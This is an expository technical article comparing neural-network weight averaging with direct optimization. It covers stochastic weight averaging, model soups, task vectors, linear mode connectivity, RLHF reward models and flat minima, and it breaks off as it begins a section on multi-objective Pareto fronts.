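# Weight averaging versus direct optimization, and what the difference means for optimizing rewards

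## What is being compared when averaging is set against direct optimization?

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, called weights or parameters. When networks share a layout, their weights correspond one to one, so each weight in the new network can be set to the mean of the corresponding weights in the originals. The new network is the same size as each original and takes no more computation to run.

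In ordinary training, by contrast, the developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples, and lowers it by gradient descent. This means repeatedly changing the weights by a small step in the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of the examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent), so the path through the space of possible weights is jittery. The developer wants the network to do well on new examples, but its performance on a test set kept out of training can be much worse than on the training set.

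Each step of gradient descent is meant to lower the loss, while averaging combines existing weights without computing a gradient. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin et al., 2018) reported that averaged weights often had slightly worse training loss than the weights training had reached, but substantially better test error, even though there is no obvious reason to expect the midpoint of two good settings to be good.

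How often this happens depends a lot on which average and which test one has in mind. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, started from CLIP, an image model that had already gone through pretraining (a long first stage of training on broad data), and fine-tuned it 72 times. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a narrower task, here the photo-classification benchmark ImageNet. The best single network classified 80.38% of ImageNet test photos correctly. The plain average of all the networks managed 79.97%, which is a loss. A "greedy" average, which adds networks one at a time and keeps only those that don't hurt accuracy on held-out images, reached 81.03%. Then on five harder test sets, including sketches and other unusual renderings, the plain average came out ahead of both: 51.45%, against 50.75% for the greedy average and 47.83% for the best single network.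 (The greedy recipe also lets a little optimization in by the back door, since held-out accuracy decides who gets in.)

### Four things people average

*Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, sorts averaging by whether the networks being averaged come from one training run, several runs on the same data, or several runs on different data. Work on rewards needs another category for networks that score other networks' answers. The alternative to averaging is different in each category.

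| What gets averaged | How the ingredients differ | The direct alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (saved copies) from one run | Moment in training | The final weights of the run |
| Several runs on one objective | Learning rate, data order, random seed and so on | The best single run |
| Runs on different objectives | The loss or reward itself | Joint training: one run on the combined objective |
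| Reward models | Settings and data order, with the same preference data | One reward model |

Stochastic weight averaging (Izmailov et al.) belongs in the top row, and model soups belong in the row below it. Neither involves a combined objective. Averaging can be compared with optimizing a combination only when the runs were trained on different objectives. A soup that beats the best of 72 ImageNet runs is evidence about how to use those runs, but not about whether to train on two rewards jointly or separately.

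*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into a single reward model, then trains a language model against it in the usual way. The language model's own weights still come from direct optimization, but the averaging changes the reward they are optimized for.

### The two routes written out

In reinforcement learning a developer raises a reward where a supervised trainer would lower a loss. Suppose there are $N$ rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, perhaps one for how complete a summary is and one for how accurate it is. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, set the two routes side by side. The direct route mixes the rewards and trains once:

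$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \mu_i R_i(\theta).$$

The averaging route trains once per reward, always from the same pretrained weights, and mixes the results:

$$\theta_i = \arg\max_\theta R_i(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i.$$

Both the $\mu_i$ and the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative, and each set sums to one. (Real training only approximates the "arg max" in both cases.) One practical difference is that the developer must choose the $\mu_i$ before training, so covering many trade-offs takes many training runs. The developer chooses the $\lambda_i$ after training, so $N$ runs are enough for any number of mixtures.

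The two formulas look alike but generally give different answers. Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$, and the rewards are $R_1 = -\theta^2$ and $R_2 = -9(\theta-1)^2$. Training separately on each reward gives $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, whose plain average is 0.5. Training on the equal mixture of the two rewards gives 0.9, because $R_2$ falls off much more steeply. On that mixture, the joint solution scores −0.45 and the average scores −1.25. If the two rewards were equally steep, both methods would give 0.5. Tuning the averaging coefficients to $\lambda_2 = 0.9$ would also recover the joint solution exactly, so it matters whether an experiment fixes $\lambda$ at $\mu$ or searches for it.

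By definition, no average can score higher on the combined objective than a true maximizer of that objective. So when an average does better, either the joint training run stopped short of the maximum or the comparison used a different measure from the one in training, such as new data or another reward.

The same operation is often written in terms of task vectors. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. A merged model is then $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$, the form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also uses. If the $\lambda_i$ sum to one, the pretrained weights cancel, leaving a weighted average of the fine-tuned weights. But task arithmetic doesn't require that sum, and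 the coefficients can even be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share of toxic outputs dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%. Averaging the original and fine-tuned networks could not produce this model, because its weights lie outside the line segment between theirs.

### Averaging weights and averaging answers

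There is an older way to combine networks, prediction ensembling: keep them all, run them all, and average what comes out. For $k$ networks and an input $x$ the two operations are

$$\text{ensemble: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f(x, \theta_i), \qquad \text{weight average: } f\Big(x, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \theta_i\Big).$$

The ensemble takes $k$ times as much compute to run. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, it scored 81.19% on ImageNet, slightly above the greedy average.

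An ensemble averages the outputs of its networks, so when they agree, it returns the same output. Weight averaging doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a toy network with two weights computes $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ and should return $x$. It does so with $a = b = 1$ and also with $a = b = -1$. An ensemble of these two networks returns $x$ too, but averaging their weights gives $a = b = 0$, so the averaged network returns zero for every input.

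### When the straight line stays good

Everything therefore hangs on what lies between the ingredients. Two networks are linearly mode connected when each network on the straight line between them performs at least as well as the interpolated performance of the two ends. For accuracy, in the form that Ramé and colleagues give, this means that for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\theta_2).$$

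Linear mode connectivity requires the midpoint between networks scoring 70% and 80% to score at least 75%. A midpoint at 76% meets this condition but is worse than the 80% network, so averaging can be a bad idea even when the condition holds. With several rewards, the condition is stricter because the inequality must hold for each one: $R_k(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$ for every $k$. Rame and colleagues call this a working hypothesis and test it task by task.

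The best-supported explanation for why the inequality can hold is that the networks start from the same pretrained weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of image networks from the same pretrained weights, evaluated networks along the line between them, and found no drop in performance. When they trained pairs from random weights, they found clear barriers, even when both runs began from the same random weights. They interpret this as evidence that pretraining leaves the network in a broad basin of low loss and that fine-tuning moves it within that basin. If the loss is convex over that region, then the loss at any point on the line can't exceed the interpolated loss of the two ends, which is the same inequality stated for losses.

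Distance in weight space partly explains why two fine-tuned networks connect and two networks trained from scratch don't. On clip-art images, the fine-tuned networks ended up 178 units apart and the networks trained from scratch 822. But on chest X-rays the distances were similar, at 200 and 255, so distance alone probably doesn't explain why only one pair connects.

The other part is symmetry. The toy network above had two settings with opposite signs that computed the same function. Real networks have vastly more equivalent settings, because swapping any two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch are unlikely to end up with the same ordering, so neuron 12 in one may compute what neuron 847 computes in the other, and averaging the networks coordinate by coordinate mixes unrelated weights.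 Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can remove much of the barrier. Zhan, Li and Wu study this effect mathematically for two-layer networks in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*.

The shared start also does not have to be a full pretraining run. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) trains copies of one network on different random batches and finds that, for standard vision models, the copies end up linearly connected if they are made after an early point in training. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) both still name shared early training and neuron matching as the two usual ways to get a straight low-loss line between networks, with very simple networks as an occasional exception. Curved low-loss paths between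 independent networks are easier to find, but they do not help with averaging, because the mean of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them.

### From preferences to a trained policy

Language models add a complication because the objective their developers optimize is itself a trained network. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The model and its numbers are now dated, but the steps are a good introduction to the parts of RLHF.

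They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. This gives a starting policy, a model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair has a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$.

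The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry assumption turns scores into probabilities: the chance that a labeller prefers $y^+$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

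averaged over the pairs. Say the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap of 1 amounts to a 73% probability, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and gradient descent would push the two scores past each other. Only gaps matter here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Incidentally, 73% is about as often as the labellers agreed with *one another* (72.6%), which gives some idea of how noisy the raw material is.

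Then comes the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring ones more likely, while a penalty holds the policy near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity it maximizes is the average over prompts and sampled responses of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the new policy makes a response eight times as likely as the reference does, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty subtracts $0.1 \times \log 8 \approx 0.21$ from that response's reward. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to curb overoptimization, in which the reward-model score keeps rising after the quality of the policy's answers has begun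 to fall. They also added a term for predicting pretraining text, because RLHF had hurt the model on some public benchmarks. Their final recipe is therefore joint training on a combined objective.

Best-of-$N$ sampling uses the same reward model but involves no further training. It draws $N$ responses from the starting policy, scores them, and returns the top one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the strength of this optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, using the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This gives about 1.8 for $N = 16$, about 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$, and only 10 even for $N = 60{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. It can overestimate the divergence. For example, if the starting policy always gives the same answer, the true divergence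 is zero for any $N$.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, which training pushes up. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody can compute it. Gao and colleagues simulated it by using a large reward model in place of humans and training smaller proxy models on its judgements, so they could track both rewards at once. Outside such a simulation, researchers rely on human raters or on another model that they hope is better.

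This changes what would count as a win for averaging. For an image classifier, the only gap that matters is between the training photos and new ones, but a policy also has a gap between proxy and true reward. If an averaged policy earns less proxy reward than a jointly trained one, we can't tell from that score whether it is a worse policy or has exploited fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

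## Why can averaged weights do better than the weights training converges to?

The simplest case has one training run, one loss and one weight. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its best value, and let the loss be $L(x) = hx^2/2$, where the curvature $h$ measures how sharply the loss bends. The exact gradient is $hx$. But each step uses a random batch of examples, so its gradient is off by some error $\xi_t$, which has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from step to step. With learning rate $\eta$, one step gives

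$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(hx_t + \xi_t) = (1-\eta h)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum, and the second knocks it about. After a while the two balance and the variance $V$ of the weight stops changing. Solving $V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2$ gives

$$V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

For $h = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, that is $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$. The weight typically sits about 0.23 from the minimum, and more steps at this learning rate won't bring it closer.

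Averaging 1,000 successive values of the weight (its "iterates") cancels most of their error, because some lie to the left of the minimum and some to the right. Each iterate keeps 90% of the previous one's displacement, so averaging all 1,000 reduces the variance only about as much as averaging 53 independent draws would. The variance of the mean is roughly $\sigma^2/(h^2 n) = 0.001$, about a fiftieth of a single iterate's, and the expected loss falls by the same factor.

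If a network has a million weights that all behave like this one, each iterate ends up about 229 units from the minimum, almost never more than one unit nearer or farther. Waiting longer is therefore unlikely to produce an iterate much closer to the minimum. The iterates all lie on a thin shell around the minimum, while the mean of 1,000 of them is only about 32 units from it. Izmailov and colleagues use this geometry to explain why averaging reaches points that gradient descent itself doesn't visit.

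### Averaging as a lower learning rate

A more familiar way to reduce the noise is to lower the learning rate. At a rate of 0.002, a single iterate also has a variance of about 0.001, but training is slower. Without noise, a weight that starts 10 units from the minimum needs about 2,900 steps to get within 0.03 of it, compared with 55 steps at a rate of 0.1. Developers therefore usually start with a high learning rate and lower it during training, which is called annealing or decay. In the toy problem, if the rate at step $t$ is $1/t$, the iterate after 1,000 steps has a variance of 0.001, the same as the mean of the constant-rate run.

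That agreement is no accident. Write $g_j$ for the gradient used at step $j$, counting from zero. After $k$ steps at a constant rate, the weights are $\theta_0 - \eta(g_0 + \dots + g_{k-1})$. Averaging the weights after steps 1 to $n$ gives

$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{n}\Big)g_j.$$

The first gradient counts in full towards the average because all $n$ iterates include it, while the last counts for $1/n$ because only one does. Averaging therefore puts the network exactly where it would be if the same gradients had been applied with a learning rate that decreased linearly towards zero. This holds for any loss. But a run that actually lowered its learning rate would follow a less noisy path, and so would produce different gradients.

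With a single step, even that difference disappears, because averaging the weights from before and after the step gives the same result as taking half the step. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) conclude that, for a noisy quadratic, the best step is twice as long when the developer returns the mean of those two points as it would be otherwise.

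### The cost of old weights

An average also includes weights from before the run got close to the minimum. If the toy weight starts at 10 and there is no noise, the last of the first 1,000 iterates is practically zero, but their mean is 0.1. The square of that mean is ten times the variance that noise would leave in the average. In this example, the problem is easy to fix by leaving out the first hundred steps.

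Directions with little curvature are harder. With $h = 0.01$, each step covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance. After 1,000 steps the weight is still at 3.7, and the mean of its path is at 6.3. In this direction the average is simply a less trained network. (Annealing has a version of the same problem. The $1/t$ schedule that worked so well for $h = 1$ would leave this weight at about 9.3.)

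*EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) works out this trade-off for any number of weights, treating training as a continuous process of length $T$. The starting point's effect on the last iterate decays exponentially, but the iterate's error never falls below a noise floor set by the learning rate. The average has no such floor. Its squared error has a noise part that shrinks like $1/T$ and a part from the starting point that shrinks like $1/T^2$, which can still be larger in a short run.

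They then remove the lag with a correction. In the one-weight problem, it amounts to

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \frac{x_n - x_0}{n\eta h}.$$

In the low-curvature example, the mean is 6.3, the weight has moved from 10 to 3.7, and $n\eta h = 1$. The correction is therefore −6.3, which puts the estimate at the minimum even though no iterate has been close to it. But computing the correction requires the curvature, which for a language model would be a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, far too large to store.

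The practical method, BEMA (bias-corrected exponential moving average), replaces the matrix with a single number that shrinks during training. It adds the correction to an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average in which older weights count for less and less. Block and Zhang tested BEMA by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on a public collection of instructions and answers. The plain EMA improved more slowly than ordinary training at first but ended with a lower test loss. BEMA did better than both, on loss and on reading and arithmetic questions. Making the correction too strong severely hurt performance on one of the benchmarks, probably because the loss isn't quadratic.

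Of the averaging speeds they tried, the one with the best benchmark scores also had a markedly higher cross-entropy, the loss that training was minimizing, so loss can be a misleading guide to quality.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Averaging iterates is an old idea in convex optimization theory, but it was rarely used to train neural networks before 2018. Those who did average mostly kept an EMA alongside a run with an annealed learning rate, where it made little difference. Izmailov and colleagues instead kept the learning rate high while collecting the weights. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), works as follows.

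1. Train the network in the ordinary way, typically for about 75% of the planned number of epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data).
2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, or with one that repeatedly falls and then jumps back up.
3. Save the weights after every epoch, or at the low point of every cycle, and fold them into a running mean: $\theta_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow (n\,\theta_{\text{SWA}} + \theta)/(n+1)$.
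4. If the network uses batch normalization, run the training data through the averaged network once more. Such layers rescale signals using statistics gathered during training, and the averaged network has none because it never ran.

The gradient updates never use the average, so the run itself is the same whether or not anybody computes one.

Izmailov and colleagues tested SWA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for three standard image networks:

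| Network and data | Ordinary training | SWA, same budget | SWA, 1.5 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

The last column is fairer than it looks, since they had set the ordinary budget at the point where further ordinary training stopped helping. The ImageNet comparison is looser. They ran SWA for ten more epochs on networks that others had already trained, which raised ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97% and two other networks by 0.6 and 0.8 points, but the baselines didn't get the extra epochs.

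In a side experiment close to the toy problem, a Wide ResNet was trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs without lowering the learning rate. Individual networks from along the training run were about 65% accurate. Averaging the weights from epoch 140 onwards gave a network with 81.7% accuracy, slightly better than ordinary training with a decaying learning rate.

### A valley with a cliff on one side

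So far the noisy quadratic accounts for everything. But it also predicts that the average should have a *lower* training loss than the iterates, and it gives no reason why the average should beat a properly annealed run. That doesn't fit the slightly worse training loss and better test error that Izmailov and colleagues reported. (One sentence in their paper has the 1.5-point difference in test error the wrong way round. Their accuracy table and the paragraph that follows show that SWA had the lower error.)

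Their explanation starts from the fact that a training set is only a sample. Another sample from the same source would give a slightly different loss surface, so the surface for new data is roughly a shifted copy of the training surface. This shift moves the best weights away from the training minimum only if the valley is asymmetric. In a symmetric valley with a loss of $hx^2/2$ and a shift of $s$ that is equally likely to go left or right, the expected test loss is $h(x^2+s^2)/2$, which is still lowest at the training minimum.

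Take a valley whose floor slopes gently down to the right and ends at a cliff:

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0.1\,(1-x) & x \le 1\\ 10\,(x-1) & x > 1.\end{cases}$$

The training minimum is at $x = 1$, at the foot of the cliff. Suppose the test surface is the same valley shifted by 0.2 to the left or right with equal probability. At $x = 1$ the test loss is then either 2 or 0.02, which averages 1.01. Halfway along the floor, at $x = 0.5$, it is either 0.03 or 0.07, which averages 0.05. Moving from $x = 1$ to $x = 0.5$ therefore raises the training loss from 0 to 0.05 but lowers the expected test loss from 1.01 to 0.05.

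Gradient descent with a constant learning rate also produces that halfway point, even without noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves 0.01 to the right along the floor at each step. When it crosses the edge, the steep gradient sends it back by a full unit and the cycle repeats. Over a cycle of about a hundred steps, the mean position is 0.5. If the learning rate falls towards zero, the weight settles at the foot of the cliff instead.

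Real networks seem to have such cliffs. Izmailov and colleagues evaluated networks along the straight line through the SWA weights and the annealed weights. The annealed weights lay near the edge of a wide, flat region of the training loss, with a steep rise just beyond, and the test curve was visibly shifted relative to the training curve. SWA had moved towards the middle of the same flat region.

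They also moved away from each of the two networks in ten random directions. They had to go considerably farther from the SWA weights than from the annealed weights before the error rose by the same amount. Every random direction from the annealed network increased its test error, even though moving toward the SWA network reduces it. In a space with millions of dimensions, ten random directions almost certainly miss the one that leads there.

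### Is flatness the cause?

These tests bear on the flat-minima hypothesis, an older idea that a network tends to do better on new data if its training loss barely changes when its weights change slightly. Besides the shift argument, an argument about simplicity supports this hypothesis. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts work from the 1990s, which pointed out that weights in a flat region need less precision. The network is then simpler in the sense that its weights take fewer digits to write down.

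The best-known objection comes from Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a network can be made as sharp as you like without changing what it computes. For example, the earlier toy network, $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$, returns $x$ both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. With the loss $(ab-1)^2/2$, the largest curvature at either setting is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Yet the two networks give the same answer to every input, so they must generalize equally well. Larger networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, allow the same rescaling between layers.

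This rules out raw sharpness as a general explanation of generalization, but it doesn't dispose of the SWA measurements. The two networks there come from the same run, and nobody rescaled one of them, so a difference in width could still be informative. (Averaging isn't immune to rescaling either. The mean of the two settings above is $a = 5.5$, $b = 0.55$, and the resulting network multiplies its input by about 3.)

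Experiments disagree about whether sharpness predicts generalization in practice. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020 found that measures based on sharpness tracked generalization better than any others they tried. But later work is less favorable to sharpness as a predictor. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which flatter networks did worse, and suggests that flat minima may generalize poorly when data are scarce. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams (2025) trained image classifiers with and without standard regularizers, such as weight decay and data augmentation. The regularized networks were often sharper, and could also be more accurate and better calibrated.

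Another difficulty is that a high learning rate can produce flatness by itself. In the toy problem, a step shrinks the displacement only if $h < 2/\eta$. At a rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't stay in any valley with a curvature above 20, because each step overshoots by more than the last. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) surveys theory that extends this to networks. Since SWA uses high learning rates, the training schedule might produce both the flatness and the accuracy, with neither causing the other.

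A more direct test is to compare SWA with a method that goes after flatness explicitly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces the usual loss with the worst loss in a small ball around the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Each SAM step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights, which takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) tested SWA, SAM, and averaging the iterates of SAM on 42 tasks with images, text and graphs. On two of the tasks, it also measured sharpness, as the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most.

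On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, the results fit the hypothesis. The curvature was 673 for the ordinary network, 265 for SWA, 237 for SAM and 117 for the combination, and accuracy rose as curvature fell, by up to 2.2 points. On the other task, summarizing Python code with a graph network, SWA was no flatter than ordinary training (16.8 against 16.7), yet it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 15.7 to about 16.6. SAM cut the curvature by a third but raised the score less. So in at least one case, averaging helped without any flattening that this measure could detect, though a measure that covered more than the single steepest direction might have found some.

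Across the whole set, the methods gained as much as 2.6 points and lost at most 0.3. SWA did badly on text, improving one of ten language tasks and hurting four. These were fine-tuned models from 2022, and Kaddour and colleagues averaged the baseline's late iterates without switching to a constant learning rate, so there may have been little noise left to remove. They also examined a protein-classification task where neither method helped. The points with the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss were almost unrelated, so there was no particular reason to expect low test loss in the middle of the training valley.

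Flatness is more useful for a narrower purpose, predicting what happens when later training moves the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on code and used the local curvature to estimate how much their pretraining loss would rise. The estimate was roughly an upper bound, which was looser for models pretrained on more text and for larger fine-tuning learning rates. This result doesn't establish whether flatness also limits the damage from an imperfect reward.

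### Averaged weights as a cheap ensemble

Izmailov and colleagues had another explanation, which doesn't mention flatness: the averaged network may be imitating a prediction ensemble. Write each network's weights as the mean plus a deviation, $\theta_i = \bar\theta + \Delta_i$. For small deviations, the output is

$$f(\theta_i) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot\Delta_i,$$

with an error of the order of $\|\Delta_i\|^2$. The deviations sum to zero by construction, so averaging the outputs cancels the middle term. Two individual networks therefore differ in proportion to $\Delta$, while the ensemble and the averaged network differ only in proportion to $\Delta^2$. If $f(\theta) = \theta^2$ and the two networks sit at 0.9 and 1.1, their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21. The ensemble returns 1.01 and the averaged network 1.00.

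They checked this on CIFAR-100 by collecting networks from one run with a cyclical learning rate. Successive networks gave the same label to at most 87% of the test images, but the ensemble and the averaged network agreed on 95%. Accuracy was also close on ResNet-164, where an ensemble of this type scored 79.84% and SWA 79.77%. On the Wide ResNet, however, the ensemble led by 0.8 points when both had the same training budget.

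Noise reduction and ensembling are therefore hard to tell apart for nearby networks, since both describe small deviations cancelling out. The approximation doesn't cover networks that are far apart, which may include networks trained on different objectives.

### How much of the gain survives annealing?

If averaging mainly has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, it should help a lot in the middle of a run and very little after the rate has fallen to zero. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested this in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* using AlgoPerf, a benchmark for comparing training algorithms. AlgoPerf's designers set a target score on held-out data for each task by heavily tuning four optimizers. Ajroldi and colleagues used seven of the tasks, including translation, speech recognition, medical imaging and predicting ad clicks. Their baseline was a strong optimizer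 with its best known settings and an annealed learning rate. They added either an EMA or a plain mean of the most recent checkpoints to this baseline.

The averaged networks needed, on average, about 78% as many steps to reach the targets as the networks without averaging, and the estimated saving in computing time over the whole set was 15%. Averaging over about 1% of the run worked well in nearly every case. Averaging improved the best score of a full-length run much less, though consistently, and translation gained the most.

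On a speech-recognition task, they then varied the learning-rate annealing. With a constant learning rate, averaging improved the final network substantially. When the rate fell to zero, the averaged and unaveraged networks were almost the same. They also found that averaging halfway through a long run gives about the same result as a shorter run that has finished annealing. The speed-up is therefore real, and it comes from getting roughly the network that training would produce if it were wound down at that point.

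On AlgoPerf, averaging could not replace annealing the learning rate. Averaged weights from runs with a constant learning rate did worse than annealed runs on every task except medical imaging, where the scores were too noisy to tell which did better.

### Evidence from language models

Later results for language models are more favourable to averaging. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 and 300 million parameters, the smaller on up to 32 times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends for its size. They compared annealed runs, tuned separately for each training length, with a single run at a constant learning rate, whose weight average they could read off at any point. They fixed the settings of the 150-million-parameter run early on, and the loss of its average stayed within 0.0051 of the annealed runs' loss at every later length.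 For the larger model, the average had a lower loss than the annealed runs from that point on.

It isn't certain why this worked when it hadn't on AlgoPerf. One likely reason is that Meterez and colleagues let the averaging window grow with the run, so that weights lose half their influence after about 4% of the steps taken so far. Earlier work used a fixed window and found that averaging fell somewhat short of annealing. Meterez and colleagues also chose the learning rate with the average in mind.

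They also tested the noise explanation. Larger batches give more accurate gradients, so if annealing works by suppressing noise, a run with very large batches shouldn't need it. With batches 16 times the usual size for the smaller model, a constant learning rate with averaging generally beat annealing at every training length except the shortest.

A quadratic is a crude model of a network with millions of weights, but it may be good enough for the stretch of training that averaging covers. A second paper by Meterez, Nair and colleagues, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), replaced a language model's real loss with a quadratic approximation at various points in training, continued training on the approximation, and checked the result on the real loss. Starting from checkpoints in the last fifth of the run, the approximation predicted the improvement to within 10% over the next 5 to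 10% of the whole run, but it failed almost at once when started from the halfway point or earlier.

How much averaging helps also depends on the learning rate. Ousherovitch and Wang trained small language models whose learning rate fell to either 5% or 15% of its peak and then stayed there. Ending at the higher rate worsened the final weights by 0.0038 bits per byte of text (a measure of prediction error) but improved a partial average of the last eight checkpoints by 0.0008. The lag also showed up at the lower rate, where the full average of the eight checkpoints was worse than the final weights, and the best result came from going only 40% of the way from the final weights to the average. These effects are small and averaged over five repetitions with different data orders, but in every repetition the higher rate suited the partial average better than it suited the final weights.

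Developers have begun to plan training around weight averaging. The released version of *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget language model, is the plain mean of six late checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes models that gradually turn random noise into text instead of writing one word at a time, and that never lower their learning rate in pretraining. Averaging cut the held-out loss of the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, from 1.006 to 0.968, and the averaged model was still better after instruction tuning. Neither project trained a matched annealed model, so these cases show that averaging improves a constant-rate run but not whether it beats annealing.

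*Training for the Model You Return* (Au and Block, 2026) makes averaging part of optimization by letting the average influence training. Its method, PACE, pulls the current weights slightly towards their running average after each update. Au and Block derived the rule for this pull by asking how best to steer training on a noisy quadratic loss when only the average counts. In fine-tuning three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, PACE achieved a lower validation loss than either ordinary training or a plain EMA, even when those two used their best annealing schedule and PACE used a constant learning rate.

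The language-model results and the original SWA results are probably different phenomena. In *Anytime Pretraining*, the models never saw the same text twice, so they could not fit the quirks of a fixed training set, and averaging helped simply by reducing noise. The CIFAR networks in the SWA results saw the same images 150 times or more, and their averaged weights did better on new images despite a slightly worse training loss. Only this second kind of gain might help with a flawed reward, because an average that merely removes noise gets closer to the optimum of whatever the training optimizes, including its flaws.

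## Do models trained separately and averaged beat one model trained on the combined objective?

Objectives often conflict. Adding facts to a summary makes it more complete, but each one could be wrong. One model may score higher on completeness and another on accuracy, so comparing averaging with joint training requires a definition of "better" that covers several scores.

One network dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other attainable network dominates. Starting from a network on the front, a developer can raise one reward only by lowering another.

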